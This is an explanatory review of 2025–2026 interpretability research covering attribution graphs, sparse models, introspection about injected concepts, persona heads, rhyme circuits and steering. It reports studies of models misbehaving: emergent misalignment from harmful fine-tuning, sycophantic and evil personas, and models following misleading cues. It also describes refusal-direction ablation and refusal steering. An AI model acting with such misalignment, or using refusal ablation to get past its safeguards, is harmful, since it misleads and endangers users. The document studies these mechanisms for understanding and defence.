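Feature circuits still depended on gradient approximations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* showed that adding transcoders to the model can make the MLP and OV parts of the graph exactly linear. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into a method for tracing a model's answer to a single prompt.

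"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" (2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If a model repeats a computation over several layers, one feature can represent every repetition, which shortens the paths researchers have to interpret.

To build an attribution graph, they run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's errors. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features, keep the recorded values fixed and add the errors back in. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because everything between one feature and the next is now linear, the input to a feature $t$ is a sum,

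$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from it to $t$. These routes can pass through attention heads, but only through their OV circuits. Each term is an edge in the graph.

For example, suppose a "Texas" feature receives $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from another feature and −1 from an error term. Its total input is 2.5, and the graph shows where each part came from. The method does not trace what caused the error term.

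The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

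The graph contained both kinds of route. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital city. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

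They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that later components read the state from these features. The changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds activations fixed over a range of layers, and within that range direct effects must agree with the graph.

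### How much of the model the graphs capture

The best evidence that a transcoder has learned the right computation would be that the model still works when the transcoder replaces its MLPs and no reconstruction errors are added back. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer research model and found that the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test left out the easiest cases. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% in this model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

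They also measured how much of each graph comes from errors. On one representative prompt, 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or tokens rather than errors. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a path can't be traced back past an error. The corresponding figures for ordinary transcoders, which are trained one layer at a time, were 78% and 37%.

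Even a graph with no errors could describe the wrong mechanism, since the transcoder only has to match the MLPs' outputs. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When the researchers perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over later layers. Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into early features.

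Ameisen and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of the simplified diagrams because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a prompt as arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### Explaining attention patterns

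Freezing the attention patterns leaves out the QK circuits. A graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why it attended to the first word. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model correctly continued with "DAG", but "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by affecting where the heads attended.

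Features can help here too. An attention score multiplies a vector at one position by a vector at another, so if we write both vectors as sums of features, and omit constants and errors, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b .$$

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained attention patterns by splitting attention scores into terms for pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. A large term identifies two features that together attract attention. They added these interactions to attribution graphs, which in principle fills the main gap in those graphs, but the resulting explanations are often not simple because many heads can jointly connect two features.

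*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. A head attends strongly to a token when the query and key align within these parts.

### Training models with sparse weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders explain a model using a second network, whose errors become part of the explanation. Training the model itself to have simple circuits can avoid this. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did so by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

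They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target when they replaced every other node's value with its average over the training data. A node is much smaller than an attention head: it can be one neuron, one channel of a head, or one place where a component reads or writes a coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

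The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal in its keys, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value and copies it to the last token, where it promotes the matching mark.

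This explains, in terms of individual weights, where the head attends and what it copies. The published description of the circuit for closing nested lists is less complete, omitting 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. In this circuit, one head measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues could still use the description to predict that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They found this error in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

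*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post about this research, compares these circuits with the indirect-object circuit, which contains 26 whole attention heads and does not explain the MLPs. The new circuits need about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. They also pass a stricter ablation test, which replaces activations with their average over all training data instead of over task prompts, and so preserves less information about the task. The comparison is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, because the model they had to explain was not designed to be easy to interpret.

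A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. For a model of fixed size, greater sparsity makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing.

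A possible compromise is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. In a test with two four-layer models, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models have related directions, but they don't show that the dense model has the same circuit.

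Korznikov and colleagues made activations sparse instead of weights. For 14 of the 15 prompts they tested, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability the model gave its answer. The median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain attention. The model's MLPs were also eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss.

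### Detecting an injected vector with transcoder features

Researchers have used learned features and attention heads to study how a language model can sometimes detect a concept injected into its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model sometimes reported one and named the concept. Steering makes models talk about the concept anyway, so the naming is not surprising. Lindsey considered it harder to explain how the model detects the injection at all, and did not establish the mechanism.

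In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for that mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. They injected 500 concept vectors at layer 37 of 62 and had another language model grade the answers. Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of the trials with one and in none of the trials without one.

Some concept vectors might just push the model towards answering "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. Both injections triggered detection in 23% of pairs. If detection depended on a single linear direction, at most one injection in each pair could trigger it.

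They then ranked transcoder features by how strongly they push the answer towards "No" rather than "Yes" and called the top 200 gate features. The highest-ranked gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activation falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction. Restoring the gates to their normal activation during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving them the values they take during an injection when there was none raised reports of an injection to at most 25.1%, so the gates control much of the answer but not all of it.

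A single transcoder feature can't produce this pattern from the injection alone, because its input rises in one direction and falls in the other. Two earlier features can. In an invented example, let $s$ be the injection strength and

$$c_1 = \max(0, s), \qquad c_2 = \max(0, -s), \qquad g = \max(0,\ 10 - 2c_1 - 2c_2).$$

The gate $g$ is 10 without an injection and 2 when $s$ is either 4 or −4. Macar and colleagues found features that act like $c_1$ and $c_2$ and called them evidence carriers. Ablating all the carriers for the top gate roughly doubled its activation during an injection, so the carriers suppress it. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only slightly. This part of the account describes a type of feature more than a specific set of connections.

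The gate pattern was much weaker in the model before post-training. Ablating the refusal direction in the post-trained model left the pattern in place. It raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, using a weaker injection, and raised false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Refusal training seems to suppress these reports through a mechanism other than the gate pattern.

### Detecting an injected vector with the model's own heads

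Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, wanted an account that did not depend on transcoders or on a language model as a grader. Their prompt listed ten labelled words. They injected a concept vector at one of the words, or at none, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first output token.

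The test used 100 concepts, 30 lists of words and all ten positions. Zou and colleagues repeated it with digits, letters and number words as labels, both in order and shuffled. They looked for two groups of attention heads.

*Gate heads* affect whether the model reports any position. Zou and colleagues trained one mask to choose 32 heads in the middle layers whose outputs, when patched at the last token, would most increase position reports. They trained another to choose the 32 heads that would most reduce these reports. Between 16 and 18 heads appeared in both sets, depending on the model.

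*Router heads* affect which position the model reports. To find them, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its value from a run without an injection. Only one or two of these replacements per model greatly reduced accuracy, all of them in a single later layer. The router heads attend to the token just after the injected word.

The table gives averages over the six kinds of label. "Clean" means without an injection.

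| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position, injected run | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| "None", clean run | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| "None", injected run | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| "None", injected run with clean gate heads | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, with router heads held at injected values | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Any position, clean run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
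| Any position, clean run with injected gate heads | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues patched gate and router outputs into a clean run. The gate outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router outputs came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router run's injection position in 38–40% of trials and the gate run's in only 3–5%. In most of the remaining trials, Qwen and Gemma answered "none", while Llama more often named one of the other eight positions.

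The fifth row of the table also indicates that the gate heads act mostly through components other than the router heads. Holding the router heads at their injected values kept the gate heads from acting through them, yet 81–88% of the rise in "none" answers remained. The study does not identify the other components.

Models may report some concepts more accurately than others because of how well the queries of gate heads align with the changes that concept vectors cause in the keys. Zou and colleagues found that the more successful vectors caused only slightly larger key changes (1.08 to 1.22 times as large), but the heads' queries were better aligned with those changes and projected onto them 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter the alignment itself.

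### Comparing the two accounts

Both studies found components that determine whether the model reports an injection, but their results on attention seem to conflict. Macar and colleagues ablated whole attention layers and saw little effect, whereas Zou and colleagues changed most answers by intervening on 32 heads. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this conflict. Zou and colleagues inject the vector at an earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the last token. In Macar and colleagues' study, evidence carriers respond at the last token one layer after the injection, which suggests that the vector is already present there. Macar and colleagues also ablated one layer at a time, which could miss heads in different layers that compensate for one another.

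Zou and colleagues object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation. This is a fair criticism of the features' labels and the proposed links between them. It matters less for the gate experiments, because Macar and colleagues made their changes in the original model, so the directions that gate features define do affect its answers. Gate features also give some evidence of what the gates respond to, since many are active around negative answers in ordinary text.

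Using whole heads avoids the reconstruction problem, but each of the 32 gate heads probably has other functions, which is the problem that led researchers to features. A mask trained to change the answer also does not show what any one head contributes. The evidence that the groups have different roles is still strong, because the result held in three model families, and heads chosen using digits in order also worked with the other labels.

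The studies also differ on what the models detect. Macar and colleagues propose that the carriers together cover many possible disturbances. Zou and colleagues argue against a general detector, because every model correctly located random vectors of the same size less than 7% of the time. But they had selected their concepts from the vocabulary for high accuracy, and had not selected the random vectors. A fairer test would compare random vectors with randomly chosen concepts.

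## 2025–2026: Finding the components that write a direction

Most of the circuits described so far concern behaviours that can be identified from one output token, such as a name or a label. Many broader behaviours, such as playing a character or giving harmful advice, have no such token because they extend over a whole response, which could begin with almost any word.

A known direction $d$ offers another way to score a patch. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and $h'$ is the activation there after the patch, the score is

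$$d^\top h' - d^\top h$$

instead of a change in the logit difference, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. The study of features upstream of refusal in Gemma-2-2B used a gradient version of this score.

Unlike the projection of a component's output onto $d$, the patching score includes indirect effects, such as head B's effect through the neuron in the earlier invented example. But it doesn't measure what happens after the chosen layer, and it depends on what the direction represents. If a misalignment direction also captures a blunt tone, some of the heads found with it may affect only the tone.

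### Three heads for six personas

In *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked backward from a persona direction to trace how a model role-plays. In their account, the model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable representation of it, and turns that into words. In long conversations, models often drift back to a generic assistant style. Qin and colleagues found that the persona signal is often still present then, but too weak. Strengthening it during generation made the model more consistent and largely preserved its reasoning ability.

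Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the heads that write persona directions directly. They used six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and compared system prompts that induce each trait with prompts that suppress it. Let $\Delta w_i$ be the difference between the two conditions in what head $i$ writes to the residual stream, averaged over the response. The head's score is its dot product with the difference for its whole attention layer:

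$$s_i = \Delta w_i^\top \sum_k \Delta w_k .$$

The layer was chosen by tracking how the persona direction changed through the network. The direction changed sharply after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, then stayed nearly constant. Adding the persona vector to the attention output at these layers strengthened the trait, while adding it to MLP outputs had little effect.

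In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas, and steering any one of them strengthened the traits. Izawa and colleagues also zero-ablated high-scoring heads in Qwen while the system prompt asked for a persona. This sharply lowered the trait scores, but ablating random heads did not. The ablation extended beyond layer 20 to heads in layers 15 and 19, so it doesn't show that the three heads alone are responsible. In two larger models, high-scoring heads appeared in several layers.

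The same heads serve personas as different as evil and humorous, so they probably don't determine which persona the model adopts. That information must come from what the heads attend to and copy, which the score does not trace.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Earlier researchers had found similar misalignment directions in models trained on different examples. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) investigated whether the same attention heads contribute to these directions.

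They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. On 168 prompts about other subjects, a judge model rated 27–35% of the answers as misaligned, counting only coherent ones. For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir then found a direction and a layer at which to trace it:

1. They took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response, and averaged the fine-tuned model's activations over each response at every layer.
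2. They subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one, averaged the differences over the 50 prompts, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction $d$ for each layer.
3. On ten other prompts, they measured the cosine similarity between $d$ and the activation at the last prompt token, and compared the fine-tuned model with the original.

The increase was largest at layer 23 of 36 for the medical and finance models (0.076 and 0.087). For the sports model, the increase at layer 35 was larger by only 0.0001, so layer 23 was used for all three. Steering along the direction at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the finance model, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. Layer 23 is a convenient place to measure the direction, but misalignment may first arise elsewhere.

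To score a head $H$, they ran the original model on a prompt and replaced the head's output at every token with its output in the fine-tuned model. Everything else in the original model ran normally. The head's restoration score is

$$R(H) = \cos\big(h^{\text{orig}\leftarrow H},\, d\big) - \cos\big(h^{\text{orig}},\, d\big),$$

where both activations come from layer 23 at the last prompt token, with and without the patch. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.10 in the original model, 0.18 in the fine-tuned model and 0.12 after the patch. The head's score is then 0.02, a quarter of the gap between the models.

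Haseeb and Tahir scored all 368 heads below layer 23, averaged over the 50 prompts, and kept the top five for each model.

| Fine-tuned on | Top five heads |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 |
| Financial advice | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 |
| Extreme sports | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |

Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 appear in all three lists. Some overlap is likely, because all three models started from the same weights and Haseeb and Tahir built all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses. The directions are likely to be similar for that reason alone, and a head that writes along one will tend to write along the others. If the lists were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in 1,000, but this comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is.

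### Removing the heads and swapping them between models

The behavioural test is better evidence. While each fine-tuned model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its five heads with those of the original model. They used nine new prompts with 16 answers each and repeated the test with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
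| Misaligned answers, no replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads reduced misalignment more than any random set did, and the answers stayed at least as coherent. In the finance and sports models, about three-quarters of the misaligned answers disappeared. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

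The reverse experiment, patching the five heads into the original model, gave a similar ranking. On the ten prompts used to choose the layer, patching closed 22% of the gap in cosine similarity for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The medical model's misalignment therefore seems to depend more on other components. This is a little surprising, because the medical model generated all the response pairs, which one might expect to favour it.

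Heads in the same place need not do the same thing, so Haseeb and Tahir also moved the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. They measured the model's preference $S$ for a fixed misaligned response over an aligned one, using the average log probability per token. With donor $A$ and target $M$, the share of the heads' effect that the donor recovers is

$$\frac{S_{M \leftarrow A} - S_{M \leftarrow \text{orig}}}{S_M - S_{M \leftarrow \text{orig}}} .$$

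A value of 1 means that the donor's heads work as well as the target's own. The averages for the six pairs ranged from 0.59 (medical heads in the finance model) to 1.19 (sports heads in the medical model). On one of the nine prompts, the shared heads worked against the misaligned response in all three models, and the donor heads reproduced this. That suggests the heads respond to the prompt in similar ways and don't just add a constant push towards misalignment. The ratios are imprecise because some effects in the denominator are very small. Also, a model's preferences between fixed responses may not match what it writes freely.

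Nine prompts are too few to show how widely the result holds, and the experiments used only one base model, with one training run per dataset. A head's output also reflects whatever fine-tuning changed in earlier layers, so the experiments don't show that training altered these particular heads. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test any paths between the heads either, so they have a list of heads that matter but not the connections that would make it a circuit. Head 18.3, for example, might write along the direction itself or supply information to heads 21.1 and 21.4. Its restoration score would be positive in either case because all the later layers could respond. Patching it again with the later heads frozen would help distinguish the two.

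### The route to a rhyme

Studies of rhyme have gone further in testing the routes information takes through a model. To finish a couplet, a model has to carry information about the first line's last word to the end of the second line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, made difference-of-means steering vectors for pairs of rhyme families. Adding such a vector at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Steering at the first line's last word worked in all the models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, but steering at the line break after that word worked well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

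In Gemma-2-9B, they added the vector at the line break in layer 27 and looked for heads that carried its effect to the second line. One couplet began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continued with "every trick", but steering towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" the more likely ending. Steering raised the logit difference in favour of the new ending from −2.6 to 5.48. In an unsteered run, replacing the outputs of only heads 30.3 and 31.15 with those from the steered run raised it to 4.61, which is 89% of the full increase.

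Across four couplets, these two heads recovered 59–93% of the steering effect. Throughout the second line, they attend to the last word of the first line and the line break, but they contribute much only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second line. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the copied information into predictions of particular words. Steering a model's answer to a question depended on different heads.

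These heads carry the rhyme out of the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the heads in Gemma-3-27B that bring it there. They used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They measured the share of completions that rhymed with the other prompt's word. Patching the whole residual stream at the line break raised this share to 63% at the best layer. Patching at the last word worked in early layers but stopped around layer 30, where patching at the line break began to work.

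Patching single heads at the line break had no measurable effect, so Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and patched the top ones together. Patching up to three heads did almost nothing, but patching five (28.14, 28.15, 28.29, 30.4 and 30.5) produced the other rhyme 46% of the time, which is 73% of the effect of patching the whole stream.

They then used a two-stage version of path patching:

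1. Run the original prompt with only the residual stream at the last word replaced by its value from the other prompt. Save each chosen head's output at the line break.
2. Run the unmodified original prompt and insert the saved outputs at the line break.

In Gemma, a comma token stands between the last word and the line break. Ordinary patching uses head outputs from a run in which the comma's activations have also changed, so the rhyme might have reached the heads through the comma. The first stage prevents this. The five heads still produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, or 90% of the full effect, so they can get the rhyme directly from the last word. Patching random heads, heads chosen for attending to the comma, or MLPs at the line break had no effect.

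With only five prompt pairs, the estimates are too rough to put much weight on the rise from 46% to 57%. The effect also fell to 32% when Ma and Rui patched 15 heads, and they don't explain why. The experiment doesn't trace the later part of the route, from the line break to the rhyme. Heads like the two in Gemma-2-9B may handle that part, but those two were found in a different model.

Ma and Rui also found that probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though patching that position had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word before the break. A search for heads that write the rhyme at the line break would probably have found some in these models too, even though the information there has little effect.

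### A path that was not specific

A study of biased answers shows why the random heads in the rhyme experiment were an important control. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly often switches to a wrong option if the prompt contains a cue, such as "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds of cue: a suggested answer, an invented earlier answer presented as the model's own, trivia about a wrong option, and an example with the wrong label. They replaced heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs when the question had no cue.

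Patching eight heads reversed 69–92% of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind of cue out of the search, patching the heads they found still reversed 60–98% of the switches caused by that cue in the two models they tested. The four biases therefore share much of their mechanism, at least in multiple-choice questions. In free-form answers, patching the heads reversed only 16% of switches in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama.

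The researchers describe two roles. *Reader* heads attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. *Writer* heads attend mostly elsewhere, but patching them reverses many switches. These labels are based on attention and effects on the answer, not on whether a head adds to a direction or depends on one. The reader label is also uncertain because the cued letter appears in the list of options too. Without a cue, the reader heads in two other models attended most to a wrong option's letter in 22–47% of the questions where the model chose that option, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly. Some of this attention may therefore reflect the choice the model is already making.

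Gupta and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the readers detect the cue and pass it to the writers. In Gemma-2-2B, they patched three readers, first letting the writers change in response and then freezing the writers at their values from the cued prompt. They repeated both tests with three random heads from the same range of layers.

| Heads patched | Switches reversed (of 76) | With writers frozen |
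|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 17 | 1 |
| Three random heads | 10 | 3 |

The first row is evidence that the readers act through the writers. The path is not specific to the readers, though, because most of the random heads' effect disappeared as well. The writers seem to pass on changes from many heads. A single random set is a weak control, and testing more sets might still show that the readers have a larger effect than most random sets do.

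Training seems to change how strongly models use these heads more than it changes the heads themselves. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the heads into an aligned model hardly changed how often it followed cues. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, made it follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues also found that cues had a stronger effect on Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B after the final reinforcement-learning stage than before it. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the before and after checkpoints moved the effect of suggested answers in each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to its level in the other. Those layers are just below the readers, so part of what determines the strength of the bias comes before the heads that the search identified.

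### Tracing from answer tokens

All these studies rely on patching to find or test heads. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, instead trace circuits backwards from a direction by using the model's weights and saved activations. To get the direction, they run the model on each of two answer tokens alone, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and subtract one final-layer activation from the other. Call the result $r$, scaled to length one. They then run a clean and a corrupted prompt and score each component by

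$$S_c = r^\top \Delta w_c ,$$

where $\Delta w_c$ is the difference between the prompts in what the component writes to the stream. Like the projection sum, this gives only direct contributions.

For indirect ones, they work out what each head reads. Suppose the keys of head $j$ differ by $\Delta k_j$ between the prompts. Multiplying by the transpose of its key matrix gives $u_j = W_K^\top \Delta k_j$, the direction in the residual stream that matters for this difference. The share that comes from an earlier component $i$ is

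$$\frac{\Delta w_i^\top u_j}{\Delta h_j^\top u_j},$$

where $\Delta h_j$ is the difference in the whole stream at that layer. If three earlier components contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a total of 4, their shares are 75%, 50% and −25%. Saurez and colleagues do the same for queries and values. To weight the three, they recompute the head's output with every combination of clean and corrupted queries, keys and values. They then work back from the last layer and pass each component's importance on to the components that feed it.

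The method needs no gradients and never reruns the whole model with a patch. Saurez and colleagues compared its circuits with those from edge attribution patching (EAP) on indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Measured by circuit-model distance, where lower is better, their method beat plain EAP in one of 11 comparisons, tied in three and did worse in seven. EAP-IG beat their method in all 11, but the gaps were mostly small. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, their method's distance was 0.06, against 0.03 for both EAP and EAP-IG.

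These results support using answer tokens as a source of directions. They don't establish the paper's stronger hypothesis, that a component belongs to the circuit if and only if it responds differently to the two answer tokens on their own. A duplicate-token head, for example, can't detect a repeated name in an input that contains only "Mary". The method also omits layer normalisation and covers only the last token. In the indirect-object circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "John", so a trace confined to the last token can't show how they find the repetition.

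Saurez and colleagues also apply the idea to broader behaviours by taking directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy". In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering 25 heads along such directions produced the intended emotion 69.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the written instruction. For anger, however, steering worked only 24.5% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the instruction. These results show that the heads can influence the emotion of a response, but not that the model normally uses them to follow the instruction.

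## 2025–2026: Finding the components that read a direction

Researchers can look for the components that read a direction by adding the direction to the model's activations and measuring what changes later in the network. Ordinary activation patching compares runs on two prompts, which may differ in ways unrelated to the direction. If both runs use the same text and only one receives the added vector, the vector causes every difference between them.

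### Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha used this comparison to study how adding a refusal vector makes a model decline harmless requests. They computed the vector as a difference of means, much as Arditi and colleagues had, and added it at every token position in one middle layer. Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B each answered at least 99% of the harmless test prompts without the vector and at most 3% with it.

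A refusal extends over many tokens, so Cheng and colleagues treated each token of the response as a separate patching problem:

1. Generate a response with steering.
2. At each position in that response, run the model with and without the vector on the same text, which is the prompt plus the response so far. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model continues from a fixed text instead of its own predictions.
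3. Find the most likely next token in each run, $y$ with steering and $y^*$ without. The metric $m$ is the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $y^*$. If the two tokens are the same, skip the position.
4. Estimate each edge's effect on $m$ with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several intermediate points. Then average over positions and responses.

Suppose the steered response is "I cannot help with that". At the first position, the steered run might predict "I" and the unsteered run "Here", so the position counts. After "I cannot help with", both runs may predict "that", so that position is excluded. The researchers also repeated the procedure on the text of unsteered responses.

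The estimated effect of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(u_{\text{steer}} - u_{\text{base}})^\top\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{h_{\text{base}} + \frac{k}{T}\alpha s},$$

where $s$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The intermediate points are runs with weaker steering, and the study used ten of them.

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers steered the model but kept every edge outside $C$ at its unsteered value. They measured faithfulness as

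$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the fully steered model and $\varnothing$ the unsteered one. The formula looks like the one in the MIB benchmark, but there $\varnothing$ is a model with every component ablated. Here, a score of 0.85 means that the circuit transmits 85% of the vector's effect. If $m$ is −4 without steering and 6 with it, the circuit would have to reach 4.5.

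Reaching 0.85 took 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen, or 8–11% of the edges after the steering layer. These figures are averages over two test sets, one of which is the harmless prompts. When only the edges outside the circuit could respond to the vector, it lost almost all of its effect, which is good evidence that the search did not miss a second, independent route. But 16,100 edges are far too many to interpret one by one.

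### Three vectors with similar circuits

Refusal vectors can be trained as well as computed from a difference of means. For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues used the difference of means and also trained two vectors, one to make the desired responses more likely and one to make them more likely relative to undesired ones. The three vectors point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (angles of about 84 and 65 degrees).

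The vectors' circuits were nevertheless similar. About 90% or more of a smaller circuit's edges were also in a larger one, whichever vectors the two came from. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the other vectors, while random circuits twice the size transmitted less than 10%.

Some agreement is likely because all three vectors enter at the same layer and lead to similar words, so the edges that promote those words will matter in each case. The result shows that the vectors share routes through the network, but the components on those routes may not do the same thing with each vector, since an edge could carry different information for different vectors.

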